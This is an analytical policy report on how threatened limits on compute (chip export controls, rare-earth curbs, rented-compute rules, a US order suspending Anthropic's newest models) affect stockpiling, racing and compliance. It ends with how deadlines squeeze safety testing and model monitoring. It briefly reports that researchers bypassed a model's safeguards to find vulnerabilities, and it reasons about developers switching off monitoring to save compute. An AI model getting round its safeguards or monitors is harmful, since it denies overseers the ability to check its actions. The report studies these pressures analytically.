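On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union also stopped. The United States then carried out 37 test explosions in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October, some of them very small. The Soviet Union had halted its tests in the spring, but it resumed on 30 September and continued into the first days of November.

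| | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American tests | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviet tests | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 |

Eisenhower's offer caused only part of the increase, since the United States had begun a large test series in the Pacific in April. Even so, the two countries carried out many tests in the last weeks.

The moratorium held until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The two countries carried out 111 tests from 1958 to 1960, fewer than the 144 they would have carried out at the 1957 rate. A rush can therefore be tolerable if the limit lasts and the harm depends on the total amount of the activity. It is much less tolerable if one event could do most of the harm, because a limit meant to prevent a single dangerous training run fails if the project completes that run the week before the limit takes effect.

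### Announced, sudden, phased and retroactive limits

| Limit | Effect on the rush | Chance to comply | Main cost in fairness or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced with a date | Strong, especially near the date | Good | Favours buyers with cash and storage |
| Sudden | Little before the first one, but buyers may hold larger reserves afterwards | None beforehand | Disrupts contracts made in good faith |
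| Phased | Depends on whether the early steps cap quantities | Best | Can preserve the lead of established users |
| Retroactive | Makes stockpiling less rewarding, but may speed up use | Poor for past purchases | Penalises conduct that was legal at the time |

Imposing limits suddenly worked against Russia in 2022. Egorov and colleagues found no sign that trade had shifted before the first two months of sanctions. But surprise is hard to repeat, because a government that imposes one limit overnight gives buyers reason to expect another. The annual tariff votes show that even a small recurring risk can keep importers stockpiling.

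The law also normally requires American agencies to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect, which gives everyone the kind of warning that set off the wetland rush. Congress has exempted export controls from this requirement, so the Commerce Department can restrict foreign buyers without notice. A regulator that wanted to limit training runs by American companies might have to give notice first.

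Phasing in a limit gives a project time to rearrange its work, but the design of the early steps affects whether buyers stockpile. If a government raises a tax on chips every year, buyers have a reason to stock up before each increase. If it instead caps each company's purchases at, say, 80 percent of last year's level from the first day and lowers the cap later, nobody can legally buy a large reserve. The cap is unfair to newcomers, because companies that bought heavily last year get larger allowances.

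A retroactive limit also covers chips that buyers already own. If a cutoff has an even chance of making stockpiled chips unusable, a chip bought early is worth 100 on average after a cutoff, instead of 200. Buying early then no longer pays, however likely the cutoff is. But the threat is hard to believe unless the chips are rented, because a supplier can rarely switch off hardware in a foreign warehouse.

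Such limits also raise the strongest legal objections. The US Constitution forbids criminal punishment for acts that were legal at the time, and American courts assume that a rule applies only to the future unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. A government that confiscated chips might have to compensate their owners. Its later assurances would also be harder to believe, because it would have taken chips from buyers who had followed the old rules.

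Tax authorities often make a change apply from the day they announce it, even if the legislature passes it months later. A regulator could announce that a coming limit will cover any training run started after the announcement. Developers would know the rule before they acted, and starting a run during the consultation period would gain them nothing if they expected the rule to pass.

A limit that also covered all the chips a company already owns could make a rush more dangerous. A company that expects to keep its chips can store them, but one that expects to lose them does best to run them as hard as it can while they still work. More chips would then go into training runs that had to finish before the deadline.

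## How Chinese developers responded to American chip controls

Since October 2022, Chinese AI developers have had to decide whether to stockpile chips, use them more intensively or do without. They have bought chips before restrictions took effect, moved some work to Chinese chips, rented or smuggled American ones, and learned to train models with less compute. The controls offered them almost no conditions they could accept in exchange for chips, so their response provides little evidence about whether developers would comply with such conditions.

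### Four years of moving limits

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad restrictions on China's access to AI chips on 7 October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers. They did arithmetic about as fast as the chips they were based on but exchanged data with each other more slowly, which kept them just inside the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the restrictions a year after they were issued.

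The 2023 update blocked both, so Nvidia designed the H20, which had about a seventh of the processing power of its leading chip but plenty of fast memory. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory as well. Each rule left some products legal to sell, but by 2023 buyers had good reason to expect to lose access to those too.

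### Stockpiling machines, memory and chips

The Netherlands announced in March 2023 that ASML would need licences to export some of its lithography machines. The requirement took effect on 1 September, but ASML could ship under existing licences until the end of the year. Bloomberg found in Chinese customs data that imports of Dutch lithography machines reached $1.1 billion that December, almost 1,000 percent more than a year earlier.

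Part of this boom was probably a rush to beat the deadline, which may explain the peak in December, but not all of it was. ASML said that most of the machines it shipped to China in the third quarter of 2023 filled orders from 2022 or earlier, which it could deliver because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, and was still 49 percent in the first quarter of 2024, after the deadline had passed. Chinese factories were also adding capacity for ordinary chips, using machines that needed no licence.

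Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory because they expected American restrictions. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from such memory in the first half of that year. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, later estimated that Huawei had collected 13 million memory stacks before the restrictions took effect, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C processors, which use eight each. The stockpile delayed a shortage, but by September 2025 SemiAnalysis considered memory the main limit on Huawei's production.

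Buyers of Nvidia's H20 had less success. In January 2025 the press reported that American officials were considering restrictions on the chip. Over the next few months ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, according to The Information. On 9 April the American government told Nvidia that every H20 sale to China now needed a licence. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Even if all those sales went towards the new orders, the buyers had received less than a third of what they ordered.

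Fear of a ban was only one reason for those orders. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and companies across China hurried to offer it to their customers. The H20 is well suited to running trained models, and Reuters attributed the surge in orders to demand for DeepSeek's model.

### Chinese chips in place of American ones

Beijing wanted to replace foreign chips long before the United States threatened Chinese AI development. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and a third round in 2024 raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. American restrictions on Huawei, which began in 2019, made the project more urgent. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made without ASML's best machines.

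The government has also created demand for these chips and for Chinese chipmaking equipment. In November 2025, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic AI chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones. A month later, Reuters reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

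Production figures are much less certain than the policy. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. The first figure is an opponent's estimate and the second is a plan, so neither shows how many chips Huawei made.

SMIC's published capacity at the end of September 2026 was equivalent to about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month, about 10 percent more than a year earlier, according to Tao (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. Most of those wafers become ordinary chips, so the figure is a poor guide to how many AI processors SMIC can make. Xiang Ligang, a telecom analyst, told the newspaper that the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck.

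Chinese chips have made more progress in running models than in training them. Tao quotes another analyst, Chen Jing, who said that processors from Huawei and its competitor Cambricon could already handle many of the tasks involved in running a model. Developers can run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, met repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's.

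### Renting and smuggling

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent the top Nvidia chips they could not buy. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. In January 2025, when the US published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that never took effect, the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

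Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, notes that cloud providers do not publish the figures, if they track them at all. The Institute for Progress's forecast that rented compute will make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027 is therefore rough.

Other companies obtained the hardware itself. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents compute to Chinese customers, of diverting chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in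 deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, only some of which may have involved chips that went to China. According to AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Singapore's government confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated Megaspeed, and Malaysia's government said it was investigating whether chips brought into the country had been re-exported.

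Chinese companies may have obtained some chips without smuggling, by buying them through foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to these subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month enforcement gap might have let the subsidiaries buy chips without a licence, although Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed.

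### Training on less compute

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a developer making do with restricted chips. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.79 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek kept V3's cost down in several ways. The model has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 chip to manage traffic between chips, because the slow connections would otherwise have left the other units idle.

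The last of these methods is a fairly direct response to American controls, since Nvidia had slowed those connections to comply with them. The others would save money for any developer, and American companies use similar ones. Even the work on connections responded to a restriction already in force, so it is little evidence of how developers respond to threats.

DeepSeek has described limited access to computing power as a constraint despite its efficient methods. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025, DeepSeek conceded in its technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

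### Washington reopens sales and Beijing refuses them

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the American government would license H20 sales to China after all. The following month Nvidia agreed to give that government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. By then the Chinese government had become the obstacle to them.

On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. It cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and American experts who had said that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches or back doors. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told them to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China.

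A kill switch would make a stockpile of chips almost worthless as protection against a cutoff, because the cutoff would take effect immediately. No public evidence showed that the H20 had one. Beijing may have feared one anyway, or wanted to protect Huawei from a competitor. Either motive would lead to the same policy, so it is unclear from the policy alone which mattered more.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200, a far more powerful chip. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. Conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of a chip to China at half of what its maker shipped to US customers and required buyers to screen anyone who used the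 chips remotely.

Washington approved ten buyers of Nvidia chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200 chips remained in Hong Kong in November 2026 because China had not approved large-scale imports, while several internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

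Hong Kong holds almost 300 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Chinese companies wanted more compute, but their government withheld it to reduce the country's dependence on a supplier that had changed its position three times in two years.

### The rule of November 2026

While Beijing limited imports of American chips, Chinese companies continued to rent them abroad. On 16 November 2026 BIS moved to restrict those rentals. Reports differ on several of the rule's terms. AP reported that it took effect immediately, but Morrison Foerster gives the effective date as 19 November, the day the government published it. Johnson describes a 90-day period for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but the section that Morrison Foerster cites gives the 90 days to data centres already serving Chinese customers, which puts their deadline at 17 February 2027.

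A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 would total almost three times the limit.

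An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several linked sites, because the compute at those sites is counted together. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers long after it bought the chips. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

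Chinese developers had plenty of warning. In January, the House passed a bill against remote access. On 7 August, Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that BIS was studying how Chinese companies rented chips overseas. By the end of that month, AsiaAI.FYI's *U.S. Cloud Export Controls* (2026) forecast new regulations in the autumn. Shortly before the announcement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule was almost ready.

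Booking compute early would not have helped much. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that every Chinese company now had less advanced compute to work with, "no matter when you actually started leasing" (Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). He expected delays in training Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad.

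A developer that already rented 2,048 H800s could finish a training run of V3's size before the 90-day deadline, because those chips could supply 4.4 million chip-hours in that time and V3 needed only 2.8 million. The largest models of late 2026 take far more compute, so a company would struggle to train one in the same period. Lau predicted delay and did not mention rushing to train before the deadline, though a company planning to do so would have little reason to announce it.

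BIS may also move the deadline or change the terms, possibly making them harsher. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing data centres need their licences. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that Washington would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

### Do controls speed China up or hold it back?

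Critics argue that the controls will end China's need for American chips sooner. The Brookings commentary made this argument when it suggested that restrictions might be accelerating Chinese progress. Lau gave this argument some support by saying that all Chinese developers would have to rely on domestic chips in the long run and that the domestic industry was advancing very fast.

Supporters of the controls reply that they limit the compute available for training the best models, as intended. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's savings were in line with the normal fall in training costs. On this view, a company that could do so much with a few thousand chips would do far more with a hundred thousand. Liang's complaint about the chip ban is consistent with this view.

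By late November 2026 even some Chinese commentators accepted part of this. Tao cites a CNBC report that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could widen through 2027. Xiang told the Global Times, a state-run newspaper with little reason to exaggerate American success, that the gap "could persist for quite some time". According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, American developers were adding to the pressure from chip controls by clamping down on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

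Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different periods. Suppose a country's compute would double every year without controls. Controls immediately halve it, but the effort to replace foreign chips then makes it grow 2.5-fold each year. After *t* years, the country has 0.5 × (2.5/2)^*t* times the compute it would have had without controls. It is behind for about three years and ahead after that. If its compute grows only 2.1-fold each year, catching up takes about 14 years.

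The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on when someone expects the decisive progress in AI. Someone who expects it within three years should care mostly about the initial loss. The extra growth matters more over a longer horizon, and it is much harder to measure because China was already subsidising its chip industry.

### Threat, cutoff or industrial policy

A response to a threatened cutoff should begin after the first public warning and before the supply stops. It should be larger for threatened goods than for similar unthreatened ones, and orders should fall after the deadline because buyers have already stocked up. Only part of the Chinese record fits this pattern.

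| Response | What came before it | How much a threat explains |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography imports, 2023 | A rule with a known date, and a backlog of old orders | Probably the December peak |
| Memory stockpile, 2024 | Press reports of a coming ban | Most of it |
| H20 orders, early 2025 | Press reports, and the demand DeepSeek created | Some of it |
| Renting abroad | Chip bans already in force | Little |
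| DeepSeek's work on chip connections | The H800's slower links | Little |
| State support for Chinese chips | A policy dating from 2014 | It added urgency |

Industrial policy and threats are hard to separate because each encourages the other. *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, an August 2026 analysis by the consultancy Creative Strategies, argues that China aims to keep its AI running even if outsiders cut off supplies, and may build capacity before it makes business sense. Such a policy responds to a standing threat, so no particular announcement has to trigger it.

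The November rule offers an unusually good test of whether the warnings in August caused a rush. If they did, Chinese companies should have rented much more compute for training between August and November, but not for recommendation systems, which the rule exempts. A company might disguise training as recommendation work, though, and an outsider would need the cloud providers' records to check. Egorov and colleagues could separate the effects of threats from those of sanctions in Russia because they had customs data for every shipment, but rented compute leaves no customs record.

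Public accounts are not detailed enough to show whether the American review led Chinese developers to spend more. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60 percent in the quarter from July to September 2026, when the review became public. But its revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53 percent in the same quarter, according to Chan, so ordinary demand could explain most of the extra spending.

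### Is any of this a race to superintelligence?

Some Chinese companies say they want to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the company's ultimate goal in September 2025. The wording of the American rule isn't evidence either way, because the Bureau of Industry and Security now calls ordinary AI chips "super intelligence" chips.

American policy is more clearly about a race. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from 2 December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, as central to the debate over the future of the controls. If that process is close, a small lead in compute could grow quickly, and Chinese leaders who believed this should want every advanced chip they could get.

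Beijing has not behaved like a government that expects the race to end within a year or two. It has left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to help Huawei find customers. It may have been holding out for better terms, or it may have assumed that its companies could keep renting chips abroad. The November rule blocks much of that renting, so Beijing's handling of the chips in Hong Kong is now a useful indicator. If it lets them in quickly, it has probably decided that getting compute now matters more than independence later.

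Even that would be acceleration and not necessarily racing. It would be a clearer sign of racing if a Chinese developer took rented chips away from paying customers before 17 February, used them for a single large training run, and released the model with less testing than its predecessor had.

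## How American developers and their government respond to threats to their own supplies

The leading AI companies are American, but they depend on Korean memory, Taiwanese factories and Chinese metals, which China has used as leverage since 2025. The US government also has leverage over these companies. In June 2026, it barred one of them from offering its best models to foreigners.

### China's rare-earth controls

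Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets, lasers and polishing powders, some of which chip factories use. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring a licence to export seven of these metals and magnets that contain them. Deliveries slowed while exporters waited for licences, and Ford stopped a Chicago car plant for a week in May.

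On 9 October China added five more elements to its export controls and announced that, from 1 December, foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would decide case by case on materials for advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. This was the closest China had come to threatening American AI directly, because the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips would have needed Chinese approval for some of their materials.

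The October rules never took full effect. China paused them for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported a further extension to 10 January 2027. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April licences are still in force. They cover dysprosium and terbium, which the strongest magnets need. China has separately paused its curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

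### What Washington traded for the metals

The American government first responded with threats of its own. In late May 2025 it accused China of holding up rare-earth licences and restricted sales of chip-design software to Chinese customers. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed to approve more licences, which was partly a concession and partly the withdrawal of a counter-threat.

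The US government made a clearer concession when it let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the administration had put H20 sales "in the trade deal with the magnets". Nvidia had also lobbied hard for those sales, so the magnets may not have been decisive.

In October Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and new controls on software. Both governments backed down three weeks later, when China paused its new rules and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule on companies half-owned by blacklisted firms. The Affiliates Rule had been in force since 29 September.

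China's threat restrained American trade policy but not American AI development. Beijing wanted lower tariffs and looser export controls, and did not ask any American developer to train smaller models or slow down. Letting China buy more chips may even have given American developers a reason to hurry, since the chips helped their Chinese competitors.

The restraint was also limited. Washington announced its rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026, eleven days before China's pause on gallium restrictions was due to end, but China still extended the pause.

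### Mines, magnets and a stockpile

The United States has also spent heavily to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals.

| Measure | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Equity stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine | July 2025 | $400 million for about 15% |
| Price floor for MP Materials' magnet metals | July 2025 | $110 a kilogram for ten years |
| Minerals agreement with Australia | October 2025 | At least $1 billion from each government within six months |
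| Planned stake in USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company | January 2026 | $1.6 billion in funding and loans, for about 10% |
| Project Vault, a stockpile for manufacturers | February 2026 | $12 billion |

The price floor protects MP Materials against cheap Chinese supply. Chinese producers can usually undercut a new mine, and private investors who expect that won't pay for one. If the market price is $60 a kilogram, the Defense Department pays the company the $50 difference from the $110 floor, or $50 million for every thousand tonnes. The floor covers neodymium and praseodymium, which were not among the seven elements that China restricted in April 2025. The restricted elements included dysprosium and terbium, which will be harder to replace.

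Gallium is more promising. The Australian agreement includes a refinery meant to produce 100 tonnes a year, about five times what American industry uses directly. But most of the chips that American developers buy come from factories in Asia, which need gallium of their own.

Project Vault, a minerals stockpile, has been slow to fill. The US Export-Import Bank designed it, according to Mishra (2026) in *Mercuria pledges $500m to Project Vault minerals initiative*. In September 2026, the trading companies Glencore and Mercuria committed a combined $1 billion to buy and store minerals, according to Baskaran (2026) in *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution*. In mid-October, 18 months after China's first controls, the company running the stockpile was still choosing the first dozen or so manufacturers to receive loans. The loans would total up to $1 billion, according to the Chinese financial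 news site 金融界 (2026) in *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款*.

Stockpiling on this scale can worsen the shortage it is meant to prevent. Defence companies warned that the government's purchases could set off competition for scarce materials and raise prices, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026).

Most of the buyers Project Vault serves make cars, aircraft or weapons. Google was an early participant, but it also makes many servers and phones, so its involvement is weak evidence about its AI plans. There is no public evidence that the rare-earth controls led any American developer to train a model sooner than intended.

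### Taiwan's factories and the move to Arizona

American developers worry about losing Taiwanese chips, although nobody has announced a cutoff. An earthquake, a blockade or a war over the island could stop shipments with little warning, and other suppliers would need years to fill the gap.

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory, a $12 billion project, in 2020. By March 2025 it had raised its planned American investment to $165 billion. The first factory was producing chips by then, and in October 2025 Nvidia presented the first wafer made there for its Blackwell AI chips.

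Chips made in Arizona still depend on Taiwan, because nearly all advanced packaging happens there. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona but does not expect to start production until 2028. Until TSMC or Amkor can package chips in quantity in Arizona, losing Taiwan would also hold up chips made in Arizona. TSMC has said that when all its planned American factories are finished, they will provide about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity, which leaves the rest in Taiwan.

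Fear of losing Taiwan is only one reason chip production is moving to the United States. The American government also gave TSMC a $6.6 billion grant, and Trump threatened tariffs on imported chips. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed, in return for lower tariffs, that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States and its government would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The American tariff threat may have mattered most. A government that controls access to a large market can push a supplier to build factories in safer places.

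The US government has also supported a domestic alternative, taking a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, the largest American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion in August 2025. These measures all diversify supply over a period of years, and they are not evidence that developers are training models faster because they expect to lose Taiwan's chip supply.

### Buying memory before anyone makes it

Memory is scarce because demand has outgrown factory capacity, and no government is threatening to withhold supplies. Developers have responded by reserving future output. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 memory wafers a month, which press reports estimated at about 40 percent of world production. Later that month SK Hynix said customers had already reserved its entire 2026 output. Micron said the same of its high-bandwidth memory in December.

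These orders work like a stockpile of parts that have not been made yet. They avoid storage costs and the risk of holding outdated parts, but they are less secure than goods in a warehouse. A contract gives a developer priority over other buyers but no protection if South Korea's government forbids the export, and a letter of intent may not bind even the seller.

Each large reservation of memory can also prompt others, because it leaves less for the remaining buyers and gives them more reason to order early. A threatened cutoff would produce the same pattern, but growing demand is enough to explain it here.

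### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. It would restrict exports of other technologies, including designs for AI chips built in stacked layers.

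The draft threatens American developers much less than the rare-earth rules did. It exempts technology that companies have already released as open source or described in papers. Foreigners could also still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The leading American developers train their own models, so they would lose little even under a stricter version.

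American companies that build products on free Chinese models have more to lose in the long run. In July, Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and others whether to restrict foreign access to the companies' most advanced models, including unreleased ones. An American company worried about this can download today's models at almost no cost and keep them even if China later restricts access, but it can't stockpile next year's models.

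The public comment period closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register some technology transfers since the day the draft was published. China's commerce ministry said one motive was to prevent misuse, and cited AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. There is no evidence that American developers have made concessions, changed suppliers or sped up their work in response.

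### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either version.

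The order used export controls to withdraw permission to offer two finished models. It did not take away any chips, electricity or data. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company would comply but disagreed with the decision, and that the letter had not explained the security concern in any detail.

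The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. But a senior administration official quoted in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the order on how Anthropic had reacted when the government raised the problem.

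Anthropic then made concessions. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, more information about misuse and a share of its compute for testing. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models were available again the next day, 19 days after the order.

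This is the most complete case of compliance by a leading AI developer, and it fits the theory of coercion fairly well. Once Anthropic understood the demand, it could comply without giving up much, and the government kept its side of the bargain. But Anthropic was complying with a legal order from its own government, which it could hardly have ignored, and a foreign supplier would not have had that authority.

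Anthropic had also refused a demand in February 2026, when the Defense Department threatened to label it a supply-chain risk unless it dropped its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department then applied the label, which could drive away defence contractors. Anthropic evidently cared far more about keeping those limits than about avoiding a stricter classifier.

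The threat also remained after the June order, because Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. The company may have had Anthropic's experience in mind, although Trump had already set up a voluntary scheme for early government access on 2 June.

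Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off models a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A developer that could check this would lose only its foreign users under a similar order, so the next threat would have less force.

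Anthropic had no chance to rush before the June order because it took effect immediately. The company kept its chips and could continue training, and there is no public evidence that it sped up any later model. Its new commitments to government testing are more likely to delay a release than to speed one up.

### Why a threat might not show up as speed

| Threat or risk | Documented concession | Diversification | Stockpiling | Faster AI development |
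|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rare-earth controls | H20 sales, pause of the Affiliates Rule | Mines, refineries, magnet plants | Project Vault | No evidence |
| Loss of Taiwan's factories | Nobody made a demand | Arizona factories, stake in Intel | No clear evidence | No evidence |
| Memory shortage | Nobody made a demand | No clear evidence | Orders a year or more ahead | No evidence |
| China's draft AI controls | None known | None known | None known | No evidence |
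| June order to Anthropic | New classifier, earlier government access | None known | Not possible | No evidence |

American spending on AI also rose sharply over the same period, but it was already rising before April 2025, and customer demand and competition between developers can explain most of the increase.

Rushing would also have done little good against most of these threats. A shortage of rare earths would slow only the supply of new chips, so a developer would have reason to order chips early but not to finish a training run before the controls began.

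The lack of evidence is still only weak reassurance, because a developer that hurried in response to a threat might never say so. The leading American developers also already use nearly all the compute they can get, so they have few idle chips they could use to speed up. If a threat pushed one of them to go faster, the developer would have to save much of the time by shortening testing and review.

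## How compressed deadlines affect safety work at AI developers

Developers do most of their testing for dangerous abilities on a finished or nearly finished model, so earlier delays reduce the time left for it. For example, a developer with 90 days of rented compute left might plan to spend 60 days training a model and 30 testing it. If training takes 15 days longer than planned, only 15 days remain for testing.

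Another week of testing is also hard to justify, because the delay is obvious but the week helps only if the model has a serious flaw and the testers find it. If the chance of a flaw is 10 percent and testers would find it in a week one time in five, they would find nothing in 49 of every 50 such weeks. A clean result is also hard to interpret. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many questions about the state of the science and the independence of outside evaluators. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control* (2026) argues that the most advanced models are exposing the limits of current tests.

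Safety work also needs compute, which a cutoff makes scarcer. Monitoring models adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run them, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for research and 20 to monitor it. If a cutoff reduces the total from 120 to 90, the same ratio leaves 75 for research. Switching off the monitoring would recover 15 of the 25 units that research lost.

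A chip cutoff sets a deadline for training but not for release. A developer that finishes its training run in time can test the model later on its remaining chips, because testing takes far less compute than training. But it may lack the compute to retrain the model to fix any problems the tests find. A cutoff therefore threatens safety work during the run, such as monitoring and containment, more directly than it threatens testing before release.

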